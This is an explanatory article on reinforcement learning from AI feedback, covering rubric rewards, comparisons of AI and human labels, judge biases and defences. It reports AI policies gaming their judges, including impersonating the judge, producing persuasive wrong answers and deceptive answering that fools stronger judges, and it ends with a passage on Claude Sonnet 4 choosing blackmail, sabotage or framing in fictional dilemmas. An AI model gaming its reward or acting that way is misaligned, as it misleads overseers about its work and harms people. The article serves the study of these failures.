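| Avoids claiming that a low dose is always safe | Pitfall | 0.9 | No |

The reward is $1.7/2.9$, or about 0.59. Without the false reassurance about low doses, it would be $2.6/2.9$, or about 0.90. Anyone inspecting the training run can see why the first answer lost marks, which they couldn't tell from a bare score of 6 out of 10.

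In another version, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives a single score from 1 to 10. This version gave the best results overall, perhaps because fixed weights don't suit every question. But it is less transparent, because the judge decides how to combine the items. A generic checklist for all questions, with items such as "response is concise", did worse than rubrics written for each question.

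Gunjal and colleagues compared these methods with a plain 1–10 score, which is close to d-RLAIF. One experiment roughly separates the effects of the rubric and the reference answer. The figures are scores on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations.

| | No reference answer | With a reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| Score from 1 to 10, no rubric | 23.9% | 31.7% |
| Score from 1 to 10, with a rubric | 32.0% | 35.9% |

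Either ingredient alone raised the score by about eight points, and both together raised it by twelve. So part of the benefit of rubrics comes from the expert knowledge in the reference answers. Rubrics written by people did about as well as the best AI-written ones, at 34.8%. HealthBench also grades answers with rubrics, which probably favours models trained on them. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, the best rubric method improved on the plain score by 7% in relative terms, compared with up to 31% on HealthBench.

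The reward from a checklist also depends on the model that ticks the items. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used GPT-4o-mini as the judge on medical questions. During training, the share of newly ticked items that three stronger models all rejected rose from 39% to 65%.

Developers now also use rubrics for questions with a single right answer. In mathematics, a program can check the final result, but a solution can reach the right result through faulty steps. According to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), some developers combine the automatic check with rubrics that penalise those steps. Other methods train the model that writes the rubrics. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes one, EvoRubrics, that improves the rubric writer and the policy together, and others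 that alternate between training the rubric writer and the judge.

### Models that judge their own answers

A policy can improve without a separate or stronger model as its labeller. In Lee and colleagues' d-RLAIF experiment on helpful dialogue, the policy improved with a frozen copy of its starting model as the labeller. This can work if a model recognises good answers more reliably than it writes them, because training then moves its writing towards its own judgement.

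*Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026) applies the idea to agents that split a task into subtasks. For each subtask, the policy writes a new rubric and uses it to score its own finished attempts. Agents trained this way completed 72.3% of test tasks, compared with 73.1% when Kimi, a much stronger outside model, wrote and applied the rubrics. The difference is within the variation between training runs.

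When the researchers also trained the policy to write better rubrics, success rose to 74.8%, slightly above the result with Kimi. The policy had only four billion parameters, so it seems a small model can supply useful rewards for itself. But the training rewarded rubrics whose scores matched verified outcomes, so the model still relied on an outside check of whether the task had succeeded. Many of the open-ended requests that RLAIF was designed for have no such check.

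### What laboratories say about their own models

DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), gives one of the clearest accounts of self-judging in a large released model. According to the report, programs and test cases supply the rewards for tasks that are easy to check. For other tasks, DeepSeek has replaced reward models that output a single number with the policy itself, which judges answers against rubrics. Reinforcement learning trains both its judging and its writing, whereas in Google's experiment only the writing changed.

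DeepSeek used this method to train specialist models with GRPO, then trained the final model to match the outputs of more than ten specialists. The company still used "a minimal set of diverse human annotations". Its description omits how many there were and whether people or models wrote the rubrics. DeepSeek credits the method with robust scoring and better performance, but doesn't compare it with using a separate judge.

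According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 also used explicit criteria to generate training data and optimise the policy.

Anthropic still trains its models with a constitution, but the document has changed a great deal since 2022. Bai and colleagues chose their 16 principles for research, in what they called an ad hoc way. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes in detail the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants from its Claude models. Anthropic writes that the document "plays a crucial role in our training process" and has final authority over the company's other guidance for Claude. These statements don't show whether an AI labeller still compares pairs of answers against the principles, or how much human feedback Anthropic also uses.

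## Does AI feedback train models as well as human feedback?

Models trained on AI labels have performed about as well at summarization and helpful dialogue as models trained on crowdworkers' labels, and the AI labels cost roughly a tenth as much. But the best direct evidence covers only a few everyday tasks, and there is much less evidence for law and medicine. Training a model to imitate a stronger model's answers can also sometimes improve it as much as training it on the stronger model's judgements.

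### The first direct comparison

Constitutional AI used human labels for helpfulness and AI labels for harm, so it couldn't show which kind of label works better. Lee and colleagues ran the first direct test. They trained one reward model on the original human labels and another on labels from PaLM 2 Large, then trained a policy with each. All the policies and reward models started from the much smaller PaLM 2 XS.

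Human evaluators ranked the policies' answers to each prompt, without ties. The trained policies wrote longer summaries than the SFT model, about 160 characters compared with 132, and longer answers may look better. Lee and colleagues therefore also estimated each win rate for answers of equal length.

| Comparison | Summaries | Summaries, equal length | Helpful dialogue | Helpful dialogue, equal length |
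|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF against SFT model | 71% | 59% | 63% | 61% |
| RLHF against SFT model | 73% | 61% | 64% | 61% |
| RLAIF against RLHF | 50% | 47% | 52% | 50% |
| RLAIF with PaLM 2 XS as labeller, against SFT model | 68% | 59% | – | – |
| d-RLAIF against SFT model | 74% | 65% | 66% | – |

RLAIF and RLHF did equally well on both tasks, within the limits of the test. Correcting for length removes more than half of their lead over the SFT model on summaries but hardly changes how they compare with each other.

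The win rate was 71% with the large labeller and 68% with PaLM 2 XS, which is the same size as the policy. The difference was not statistically significant. With the same small labeller, evaluators preferred summaries from d-RLAIF, which has no reward model, to those from ordinary RLAIF 60% of the time.

For the third task, harmless dialogue, evaluators judged each answer separately because many answers were equally safe. They rated 88% of RLAIF's answers harmless, compared with 76% of RLHF's and 64% of the SFT model's. This is RLAIF's clearest advantage, but the ratings didn't cover helpfulness, so a policy that refused every request would score 100%.

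### Equal win rates don't make the labels interchangeable

Policies that win equally often can still have different faults. Lee and colleagues read the summaries and found that the RLHF policy sometimes invented details, such as an age for the post's author, while the RLAIF policy sometimes wrote run-on sentences. These patterns may not hold generally, because a check of 70 examples showed no significant difference in accuracy, coverage or coherence.

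The reward models differed more clearly. The one trained on human labels predicted held-out human preferences more accurately in all three tasks: 79.3% against 74.2% for summaries, 76.0% against 67.8% for helpfulness and 72.1% against 69.7% for harmlessness. Part of this advantage probably comes from learning the habits of the annotators who labelled both the training and test data. A separate group of evaluators later judged the policies, and they may not have shared those habits.

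The RLHF policy also relied partly on AI feedback. To choose the final version of each policy, Lee and colleagues had a language model compare candidate versions with the SFT model, then inspected about a dozen examples themselves. This may have made the two policies more alike.

The researchers also tried the Stanford Human Preferences dataset. After correcting for length, they found that neither RLHF nor RLAIF meaningfully improved on the SFT model. The earlier result therefore applies to tasks on which RLHF already works.

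### How accurate and how cheap are AI labels?

Larger AI labellers agree with people more often. On summaries, PaLM 2 Large's choice matched the human annotator's 78.0% of the time, compared with 73.8% for PaLM 2 S and 62.7% for PaLM 2 XS. With the best prompts, PaLM 2 Large's agreement was 69.1% for helpfulness and 72.1% for harmlessness.

The AI labeller agreed with human annotators on 78% of the pairs tested, while people agree with one another on an estimated 73–77% of comparisons in the summary dataset. However, Lee and colleagues tested the labellers only on pairs where the annotator had expressed high confidence. Those pairs are probably easier than average, which would raise the AI labeller's agreement rate.

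It is also unclear how much the AI labeler's agreement with humans affects the final policy. A better prompt raised PaLM 2 Large's agreement from 76.1% to 78.0%, and evaluators preferred the resulting policy's summaries 59% of the time over those of the policy trained with the original prompt. Yet switching to PaLM 2 XS lowered agreement by 15 points and the policy's win rate against the SFT model by only three.

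The type of error may explain this. A reward model trained on tens of thousands of comparisons can average out random mistakes, but it learns consistent ones. Many of PaLM 2 XS's mistakes came from its strong position bias. Averaging the labels from both orders of the two responses turns many of these mistakes into labels near 0.5, which do little harm.

*Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) measured how often newer AI labellers agreed with people on the same three tasks. Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, matched human judgements more often when it scored each answer separately than when it compared two answers.

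| Labeller and method | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 Large, comparing pairs | 78.0% | 69.1% | 72.1% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, comparing pairs | 72.8% | 68.1% | 60.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, scoring singly | 79.3% | 74.3% | 81.6% |

The figures for the two models aren't strictly comparable, because the test samples differed. The gap between Llama's two methods may also be partly due to how agreement was calculated. *Direct Advantage Regression* averages the agreement rates from the two orders, so a pair counts as half right if the judge's preference changes with the order. Lee and colleagues average the probabilities first, so the more confident verdict determines the result. Even so, the results suggest that single scores, as used in d-RLAIF, can be at least as accurate as comparisons.

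Lee and colleagues estimated that an AI label costs $0.06 and a human label $0.67. The AI figure is based on GPT-4's 2023 prices and covers judging each pair twice, with about 830 input tokens and 61 tokens of explanation each time. At these rates, labelling all 92,000 pairs in the summary dataset would cost about $5,500 with AI and $62,000 with people. The estimate excludes the cost of training annotators and setting up the AI labeller.

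Experts cost far more. According to *Metric Match* (2026), an oncologist's time can cost up to $500 an hour. At that rate, each label would cost $50 even if the oncologist made ten comparisons an hour.

### Learning from a stronger model's judgements or its answers

RLHF uses comparisons mainly because people find them easier than writing good answers, but that reason doesn't apply to AI models. A model can write an answer about as easily as it can judge two, and judging may take more compute because the model has to read both answers first.

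In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) asked whether developers should use a strong model as a judge or simply train on its answers. Many open RLAIF models at the time had supervised fine-tuning on answers from GPT-3.5, then training on judgements from GPT-4, a stronger model, so their gains might have come from access to GPT-4, whether as a judge or as a source of answers.

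The researchers took about 46,000 user requests from ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations, and trained several open models in three ways:

- **GPT-3.5 imitation:** supervised fine-tuning on GPT-3.5's answers to all the requests.
- **RLAIF:** fine-tuning on GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the requests, then DPO on GPT-4's judgements for the other 90%.
- **GPT-4 imitation:** supervised fine-tuning on GPT-4's answers to all the requests.

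GPT-4 then compared each model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model. RLAIF beat training on GPT-3.5's answers, often by more than ten percentage points, but training on GPT-4's answers matched or beat RLAIF for every base model. When GPT-4 both wrote the example answers and judged the pairs, RLAIF added little or nothing to training on the examples. The pattern was the same when Claude replaced GPT-4.

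Sharma and colleagues conclude that RLAIF clearly beats supervised fine-tuning only if the judge is stronger than the model that wrote the example answers and the base model is good enough to benefit. To examine the second condition, they swapped the training pairs of Llama 7B and Mistral 7B. Llama won 45.0% of comparisons after training on pairs built from its own answers and 47.6% after training on pairs built from Mistral's. Mistral won 71.1% with its own pairs and 68.5% with Llama's. The base model affected the win rate much more than the source of the answers did.

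A toy problem with 100 possible answers helps explain the limits of RLAIF. A strong teacher's typical answer ranks around the 80th percentile for quality, and a weak student's around the 40th. RLAIF improves the student, but not to the teacher's level, because the pairs the student learns from contain almost no excellent answers.

The KL-penalised objective shows why this is hard to overcome. Its best policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by $e^{R/\beta}$. For an excellent answer that is a million times rarer than an ordinary one to become equally likely, its reward must be higher by

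$$\beta \ln(10^6) \approx 13.8\,\beta,$$

or 1.38 points when $\beta$ is 0.1. A lower $\beta$ reduces the gap needed, but the reward model has seen hardly any answers of this kind, so its scores for them are unreliable. Imitation raises their probability directly.

Two features of the experiment may have favoured imitation. GPT-4 was the evaluator, and AI judges may favour answers that resemble their own. The researchers also used DPO on a fixed set of pairs, so the policy, unlike those of Lee and colleagues, received no feedback on new answers as it improved.

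Sharma and colleagues used no human labels, so their results don't contradict the finding that AI labels can match human ones. They warn against extending their conclusion to RLHF, where comparisons have an advantage because people may lack the time or knowledge to write excellent answers.

Sharma and colleagues' critique changes how to read Lee and colleagues' 71% win rate. The SFT model learned from summaries that Reddit users wrote, and evaluators preferred RLAIF's summaries to such human-written ones 79% of the time. The examples were therefore weak, and Sharma and colleagues expect RLAIF to help in that case. A model trained on PaLM 2 Large's own summaries might have done as well as RLAIF, but Lee and colleagues didn't test one.

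But imitating a stronger model can't explain d-RLAIF's 66% win rate on helpful dialogue, because the labeller there was a copy of the starting policy. The model improved using its own feedback, though on only one task. This result matters most to developers of the strongest models, who have no better model to imitate.

### A newer comparison, with GPT-4o's labels

*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) compared human labels with GPT-4o's on Anthropic's dialogues and the Reddit summaries. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B with DPO on each set of labels, then used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to compare each trained model's responses with the SFT model's on 4,000 test prompts per task.

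| Source of labels | Dialogues, win rate | Summaries, win rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| People, original labels | 51.0% | 59.4% |
| People, after cleaning | 55.7% | 60.2% |

The paper's main comparison uses cleaned human labels, which lead GPT-4o's by 6.5 points on dialogues. To clean them, Xu and colleagues trained a reward model on all the human labels, then reversed every label that didn't match the model's prediction. This changed 25% of the dialogue labels and 20% of the summary labels. They did not clean GPT-4o's labels this way.

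With the original human labels, the human lead shrinks to 1.8 points on dialogues and 0.2 on summaries. Sampling error alone could produce gaps of that size. On dialogues, neither GPT-4o's labels nor the human ones clearly improved on the SFT model, so that task is weak evidence about which source is better. The summary result agrees with Lee and colleagues' finding and comes from a newer labeller and a different training method, though an AI model did the final judging.

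### Law and medicine

Lee and colleagues write that in fields such as medicine, law and employment, judgements by trained human experts should remain the gold standard. Developers already use AI rewards in some of these fields. In their statistical survey, Liu and colleagues mention a medical system in which GPT-4o marks answers right or wrong.

*Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) gives some idea of how accurate AI marking is. Medical experts and the language model DeepSeek-V4-Pro each marked 743 open-ended exam answers. The experts passed 220 and the model passed 270. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.649, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

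These figures imply that the judge and the experts disagreed on 116 answers, and that the experts had failed 83 of the 270 answers the judge passed. If this judge supplied the reward for training, about three in ten of its rewards would go to answers the experts considered wrong, and reinforcement learning might then make such answers more common. However, the study tested only marking and didn't train a model on the judge's verdicts.

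For law, the checks are weaker. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026), the AI judge GPT-OSS-120B labelled 2,400 answers, and three other AI judges relabelled them. The new labels left the preferred answer unchanged in 91.7% of pairs and reversed it in only 1.2%, so the choice of AI judge mattered little. But all four judges could share mistakes that a lawyer would notice.

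*LegalRewardBench* (2026) found that general-purpose reward models did poorly on legal preferences. It built about 39,000 preference pairs, mostly from judicial exam questions, to train a specialist model, and used authoritative reference answers to decide which answer in each pair was better. Where such references exist, they reduce reliance on an AI judge's own legal knowledge.

### Correcting many AI labels with a few human ones

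Simply pooling human and AI labels doesn't seem to help. Lee and colleagues trained a reward model on both for the summary task. The resulting policy beat the SFT model 71% of the time, compared with 74% for a policy trained with human labels alone. The difference wasn't statistically significant. Lee and colleagues suggest using far more AI labels than human ones, or training with AI labels first and then collecting human labels on the improved policy's answers.

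Another option is to save human effort for the pairs the AI labeller probably got wrong. Xu and colleagues' method, also called RLTHF, finds them in five steps:

1. GPT-4o labels every pair, and a reward model learns from those labels.
2. The code sorts the pairs by how strongly the reward model agrees with GPT-4o's label.
3. It reverses the labels that the reward model most strongly rejects, and people label a batch of the other doubtful pairs.
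4. A new reward model learns from the human labels, each counted several times, and from the AI labels that look most reliable.
5. After several rounds, the final reward model relabels the whole dataset.

Adding human labels for 6% of the dialogue pairs raised agreement with the cleaned human labels from 74.7% to 89.6%, and adding them for 7% of the summary pairs raised it from 78.8% to 88.0%. Policies trained on the relabelled data won 58.1% of dialogue comparisons and 62.3% of summary comparisons, more than policies trained on all the cleaned human labels. When the same number of human labels was added at random, the win rates were only 52.5% and 59.8%.

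The human labels were essential, since five rounds of relabelling without them left agreement at about 75%. But the test probably overstates how well the method would work in practice. A reward model had already reversed the human labels it fit poorly, so the "correct" labels were ones that another reward model could easily learn. Producing them also required the full set of human labels that the method is meant to make unnecessary.

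For each new pair, *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) instead gives its AI labellers up to eight labelled examples retrieved from a trusted set, along with the guidelines written for human annotators.

*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026), cited in Liu and colleagues' survey, describes a method that measures the AI labeller's bias on a small set of pairs that people have also labelled, then subtracts it. Suppose an AI judge prefers the longer summary in 70% of 10,000 pairs. On 500 other pairs that people have also labelled, the judge prefers the longer summary 71% of the time and people prefer it 56% of the time. The judge's bias is about 15 points, so people would probably prefer the longer summary in about 55% of the 10,000 pairs.

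Debiased DPO (DB-DPO) applies the same correction to the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{AI set}} \ell(\hat{Z}_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{human set}} w_i\big[\ell(\hat{Z}_i) - \ell(Z_i)\big].$$

Here $\ell$ is the DPO loss for one pair, $\hat{Z}_i$ is the AI's label and $Z_i$ is the human's. The first sum is ordinary DPO on $N$ AI-labelled pairs. The second uses $n$ pairs with both labels to estimate how far the AI labels distort the loss. The weights $w_i$ adjust for any difference between the models that wrote the answers in the two sets.

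A pair contributes to the correction only when the two labels differ, so the method works best when the AI judge is already fairly accurate. In the summary-length example, if the judge and people disagree on a share $\nu$ of pairs, the variance of the correction is about $\nu/n$, compared with about $1/(4n)$ for an estimate from the human labels alone. If they disagree on 5% of pairs, the correction needs about a fifth as many human labels to reach the same variance. At 22%, PaLM 2 Large's rate of disagreement on summaries, the advantage nearly disappears. Above 25%, the human labels alone would give a better estimate. Roughly the same 25% threshold applies to DB-DPO's first gradient step.

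Xia and colleagues tested DB-DPO with judges they deliberately biased, for example towards longer summaries. Trusted labels made up 20% of the data. The table shows win rates against the datasets' own summaries and replies, with Claude Haiku 5.5 as the evaluator.

| Training data and method | Summaries | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed labels, ordinary DPO | 71.8% | 57.0% |
| Mixed labels, DB-DPO | 74.6% | 59.7% |
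| Trusted labels only, for all pairs | 81.6% | 64.5% |

The correction closed about a third of the gap between mixed and fully trusted labels. It also helped when only 5% of the summary labels were trusted, raising the win rate from 67.1% to 69.5%. With GPT-6 Luna as the evaluator, DB-DPO still beat ordinary DPO by about two points on both tasks.

The biased judges disagreed with the trusted labels on 33–37% of pairs in these two tasks, well above the break-even point. A policy trained only on the trusted 20% might therefore have done as well as DB-DPO, but the main results don't include such a policy. The trusted labels also came from Claude Haiku 5.5 instead of people, so the experiment only shows that the method can move a policy away from one AI model's biases and towards another's preferences.

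## What errors and values does an AI judge pass on?

Two AI labellers can agree with people equally often and still train very different policies, depending on whether their mistakes follow a pattern. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write a judge's score as

$$J = r_{\text{true}} + B + \epsilon,$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the answer's real quality, $B$ is bias and $\epsilon$ is random noise. Bias is reward for features that don't make the answer better, such as padding or flattery.

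### Random and systematic errors

Suppose two judges label 1,000 pairs of answers. The better answer is the longer one in 700 pairs and the shorter one in 300. One judge makes a random mistake on 30% of pairs, and the other always picks the longer answer.

| | Judge with random errors | Judge that picks the longer answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct overall | about 70% | 70% |
| Correct when the better answer is shorter, 1,000 pairs | about 210 of 300 | 0 of 300 |
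| Correct when the better answer is shorter, 100,000 pairs | about 21,000 of 30,000 | 0 of 30,000 |

With enough labels from the first judge, a reward model can learn the right ranking, although the gaps between its scores will be too small. A reward model trained on the second judge's labels learns to favor longer answers, and extra labels only reinforce this bias.

Training can also greatly amplify a judge's weak bias. Suppose a judge picks a padded answer over an equally good concise one 55% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, padding then earns a bonus of 0.2 points. With a KL-penalised objective and $\beta = 0.1$, this bonus multiplies the odds of a padded answer by $e^{0.2/0.1}$, or about 7.4. If the SFT model pads 10% of its answers, the best policy pads 45%. If the judge picks the padded answer 62% of the time, the best policy pads 94%. Human labels have the same effect. *Reward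 Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that RLHF greatly amplifies a slight preference for length in the data.

### Which biases reach the policy?

An AI judge's verdict can depend on the order in which it sees the answers. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) swapped the order of 1,120 pairs of answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gave inconsistent verdicts on 25% of the pairs, Qwen3-4B on 44% and Llama 3 8B on 76%. Newer judges also vary widely. In *BayesJudge* (2026), swapping two summaries changed DeepSeek-V4-Flash's verdict in 142 comparisons and Claude Haiku 4.5's in 908. In 794 of those 908, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose whichever summary came second.

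No published experiment appears to show a policy inheriting a judge's order bias, probably because the policy can't control where its answer appears. If the training code shuffles the order, the bias acts as random noise. If the policy's answer always comes second, all its answers get a similar bonus, which largely cancels in methods such as RLOO that compare answers to the same prompt. Order bias becomes systematic when position is linked to something else, for example if a dataset always lists one model's answers first.

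Policies clearly inherit a judge's preference for long answers. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter model on medical questions, changing only the judge between runs. Before training, 4% of the model's answers reached a 4,000-character limit. After training, the share was 16% with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as the judge, 43% with GPT-4o-mini, 76% with DeepSeek-V3.1 and 97% with GPT-OSS-120B.

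Some of the extra length was useful. When the test allowed long answers, the policies trained with each judge scored higher on HealthBench than the untrained model. But when answers were cut off at the limit, the policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B scored 20.8%, below the untrained model's 26.6%. In Mahmoud and colleagues' tests, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with a panel of stronger judges on 92% of rubric items. A judge can therefore be accurate on individual rubric items and still encourage very long answers when it gives a single overall score.

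Wang, Hao and colleagues deliberately biased the judge by adding a bonus to its score whenever an answer had a chosen stylistic feature, such as particular words, a fixed format, blessings or self-praise. The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight runs, while the judge's score without the bonus levelled off or fell. After training with the bonus for self-praise, the policy scored 36.1 on HealthBench, compared with 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without a bonus.

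Policies tended to find a shortcut sooner if the feature already appeared more often in good answers, probably because training for quality also made the feature more common. In the two runs without exploitation, the policy may have produced the feature too rarely for training to reinforce it.

An AI judge can favor its own answers. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), Gemma-4B overrated its own HealthBench answers by nearly 11 points, while Llama models showed no strong preference for theirs. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), which also covers medical questions, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the bias, so the judges were mostly responding to the text itself.

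The bias doesn't always appear. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 graded their own and each other's answers against rubrics. Each judge's average scores for the two models differed by no more than 0.012.

An AI judge can also favour models trained on its own answers. *Preference Leakage* (2025) fine-tuned copies of a small model on answers from different strong models, and each strong model then tended to favour the copy trained on its answers. That experiment used imitation, so it doesn't show whether reinforcement learning from a judge's scores has the same effect. The result is still a reason for developers to avoid evaluating a policy with the model that trained it.

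### Pleasing the judge without improving

Every judge accepts some wrong answers. When correct answers are hard for a policy to produce, it may earn reward more easily by writing more convincing wrong ones.

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) compares an AI judge's verdicts with the policy's actual accuracy on school mathematics problems, where a program can check the answers. The judge read the problem and the policy's solution but not the correct answer. In one pairing, the policy had 0.5 billion parameters and the judge had three billion. Over 150 training steps, the share of test answers the judge accepted rose from 57% to 91%, while the policy's accuracy fell from 33% to 25%.

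Wang also set a threshold at which this judge accepted 80% of correct answers. At that threshold, the judge accepted 27% of the policy's wrong answers before the policy was trained and 86% late in training. The judge was frozen throughout, so the policy's wrong answers had become more persuasive to it.

Some of these answers contain only a small error. In one problem, three children draw 5, 8 and 28 pictures. A policy with 1.5 billion parameters worked out each number correctly but gave the total as 31 instead of 41. A judge with 7 billion parameters gave this solution a score of 0.82 out of 1.

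Across 12 pairings of policy and judge, average accuracy never rose more than four percentage points above its starting level. When Wang instead rewarded the larger policy for answers that were actually correct, its accuracy rose by 5.4 points, so it could have improved with a better reward. The smaller policy made no clear gain even with this reward, so the judge isn't the only reason its accuracy didn't rise. Stronger judges were harder to fool, and with the seven-billion-parameter judge, both policies' accuracy stayed roughly level.

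Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, found the same problem in larger models at Google DeepMind. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on competition-style mathematics with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. Accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined while the reward kept rising. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of the policy's answers contained text that impersonated the judge or another participant. The policy learned to exploit the judge even faster when the judge compared two solutions.

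A policy can learn to fool even a judge stronger than the one used to train it. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained small judges to imitate GPT-OSS-120B, then used them to train policies. Policies trained with judges that didn't reason before scoring followed the usual pattern, with scores rising from the training judge and falling from GPT-OSS-120B. When the training judges reasoned first, scores from GPT-OSS-120B rose too, but the policies had learned a deceptive way of answering that fooled both judges. It also fooled GPT-4.1. On the creative-writing part of the Arena-Hard benchmark, an eight-billion-parameter Llama policy won about 90% of its comparisons with Gemini 2.0 Flash.

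### How well do the defences work?

Mahmoud and colleagues found that replacing GPT-4o-mini with GPT-OSS-120B as the training judge cut the number of rubric items wrongly marked as met to about a seventh. With both judges, about a third of the errors came from items with several requirements, where the judge gave credit when only some were met.

A stronger judge can't correct for what a rubric leaves out. When GPT-OSS-120B was the judge during training, strong judges that used the rubric preferred the trained policy to the untrained model, while strong judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Rubrics often reward an answer for mentioning something, so adding claims can raise the score even if some are wrong.

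*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) made the rubric harder to exploit by leaving out a random 30–50% of its items at each training step. All answers to a prompt were still scored on the same items, so their rewards remained comparable. GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward, and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked the results. On ResearchQA, a science test, Claude's score for an eight-billion-parameter policy fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with half the items dropped. Dropout slows this decline but doesn't prevent it, and it had little effect on the peak score.

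**Penalising a known bias.** When Liu, Harrington and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as the judge, a length penalty cut the share of answers at the length limit from 43% to 0.2% and slightly raised the HealthBench score. But *Reward Bias Substitution* warns that correcting one bias can redirect training towards another. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that corrections can also go too far: some newer reward models, trained on data designed to remove a preference for length, favour short wrong answers over correct ones.

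Averaging two judges' scores didn't help in Liu, Harrington and colleagues' tests. A policy trained on the average of Gemini's and DeepSeek's scores got 30.7% on HealthBench, compared with 33.8% for DeepSeek alone. Removing the roughly 5% of answers on which the judges disagreed most raised the result to 34.7%. The best ensemble reached 36.4%. The gain on science questions was much smaller, from 40.6% to 41.2%. GPT-4o-mini graded the HealthBench answers and was also a training judge in one of the two pairs, which could favour that pair. Comparing the judges' scores also can't reveal a bias that both judges share.

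Kenton and colleagues trained the same Gemini model both to solve problems and to criticise its solutions. The judge read each solution with its criticism, and the critic received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, about two points higher than without a critic, and didn't collapse with further training. Training on verified answers instead reached 77.3%. The critic needed a word limit because it otherwise won almost every time by writing long criticisms that swayed the judge. Kenton and colleagues tested the method only on mathematics and say that persuasive errors may be harder for a judge to detect in subjective tasks.

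Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, retrained the reward model on fresh labels over four rounds, using a large reward model in place of human labellers. Overoptimisation decreased, especially when they kept the labels from earlier rounds, but most methods gained little after the third round and some overoptimisation remained. The policy had only 410 million parameters, and all the labels came from the same large reward model. If an AI labeller has a fixed bias, its new labels will contain that bias too. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also warns that when a policy and a judge adapt to each other, the result may be a form of gaming that is harder to see.

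People can check whether a gain measured by AI judges is real. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), a majority vote of AI judges preferred the trained policy's answers in 63.3% of comparisons and the original model's in 13.3%. A majority vote of human raters preferred the trained policy's answers in 50.7% and the original model's in 8.7%, with more ties. The human raters therefore confirmed the improvement but found it smaller. They were not experts, and the test was small.

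An audit, however, needs examples that weren't used to adjust the judge. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) adjusted a judge's instructions until it matched human labels on 80% of a small set. On the full set, the same judge matched only 51.9%.

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a warning sign that needs no second judge. They let the policy read the rubric before answering, then measure how much less likely it would have been to write the same answers without the rubric. This gap tracked the scores from their panel of strong judges, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97 within each run. With a weak training judge, the gap stopped narrowing at about the point where the panel's scores stopped improving, so a developer could use it to decide when to stop training.

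### Who chooses the values?

Some of the values an AI judge passes on are intended. A written constitution lets outsiders read the standard and object to it, which they can't do with thousands of separate human verdicts. But the developer usually writes the constitution, as Anthropic did for Constitutional AI.

*Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), by Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, describes how Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. The resulting principles overlapped with Anthropic's own by roughly half and placed more emphasis on objectivity and accessibility. A model trained on them showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's principles and did about as well on language and mathematics tests. The researchers still had to choose the participants, decide how much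 agreement a rule needed and turn the public's statements into principles for training. A sample of Americans also can't represent users in other countries.

An AI judge has to apply the principles it is given, and its verdicts may not follow them. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), a Gemma model compared answers using Claude's constitution, which explicitly discourages sycophancy. A reward model fitted to its verdicts nevertheless gave sycophancy a positive weight. Reading the public constitution wouldn't have revealed this. The researchers could see the problem because their reward model gave each behaviour a separate weight. This also allowed them to forbid positive weights for undesirable behaviour.

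### Do principles carry over to new situations?

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested whether Anthropic's models behave better in unfamiliar situations after learning the reasons for good behaviour. In the main comparisons, the models learned by imitating text, with no AI judge supplying rewards, so this was not an RLAIF experiment. The results help show whether training on written principles is useful, but not whether a judge applies those principles correctly.

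The tests placed Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional dilemmas where it could pursue a goal through blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. It did so 22% of the time. Training on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which an AI behaved well only reduced the rate to 15%. When the examples also included the AI's ethical reasons for its choices, the rate fell to about 3%.

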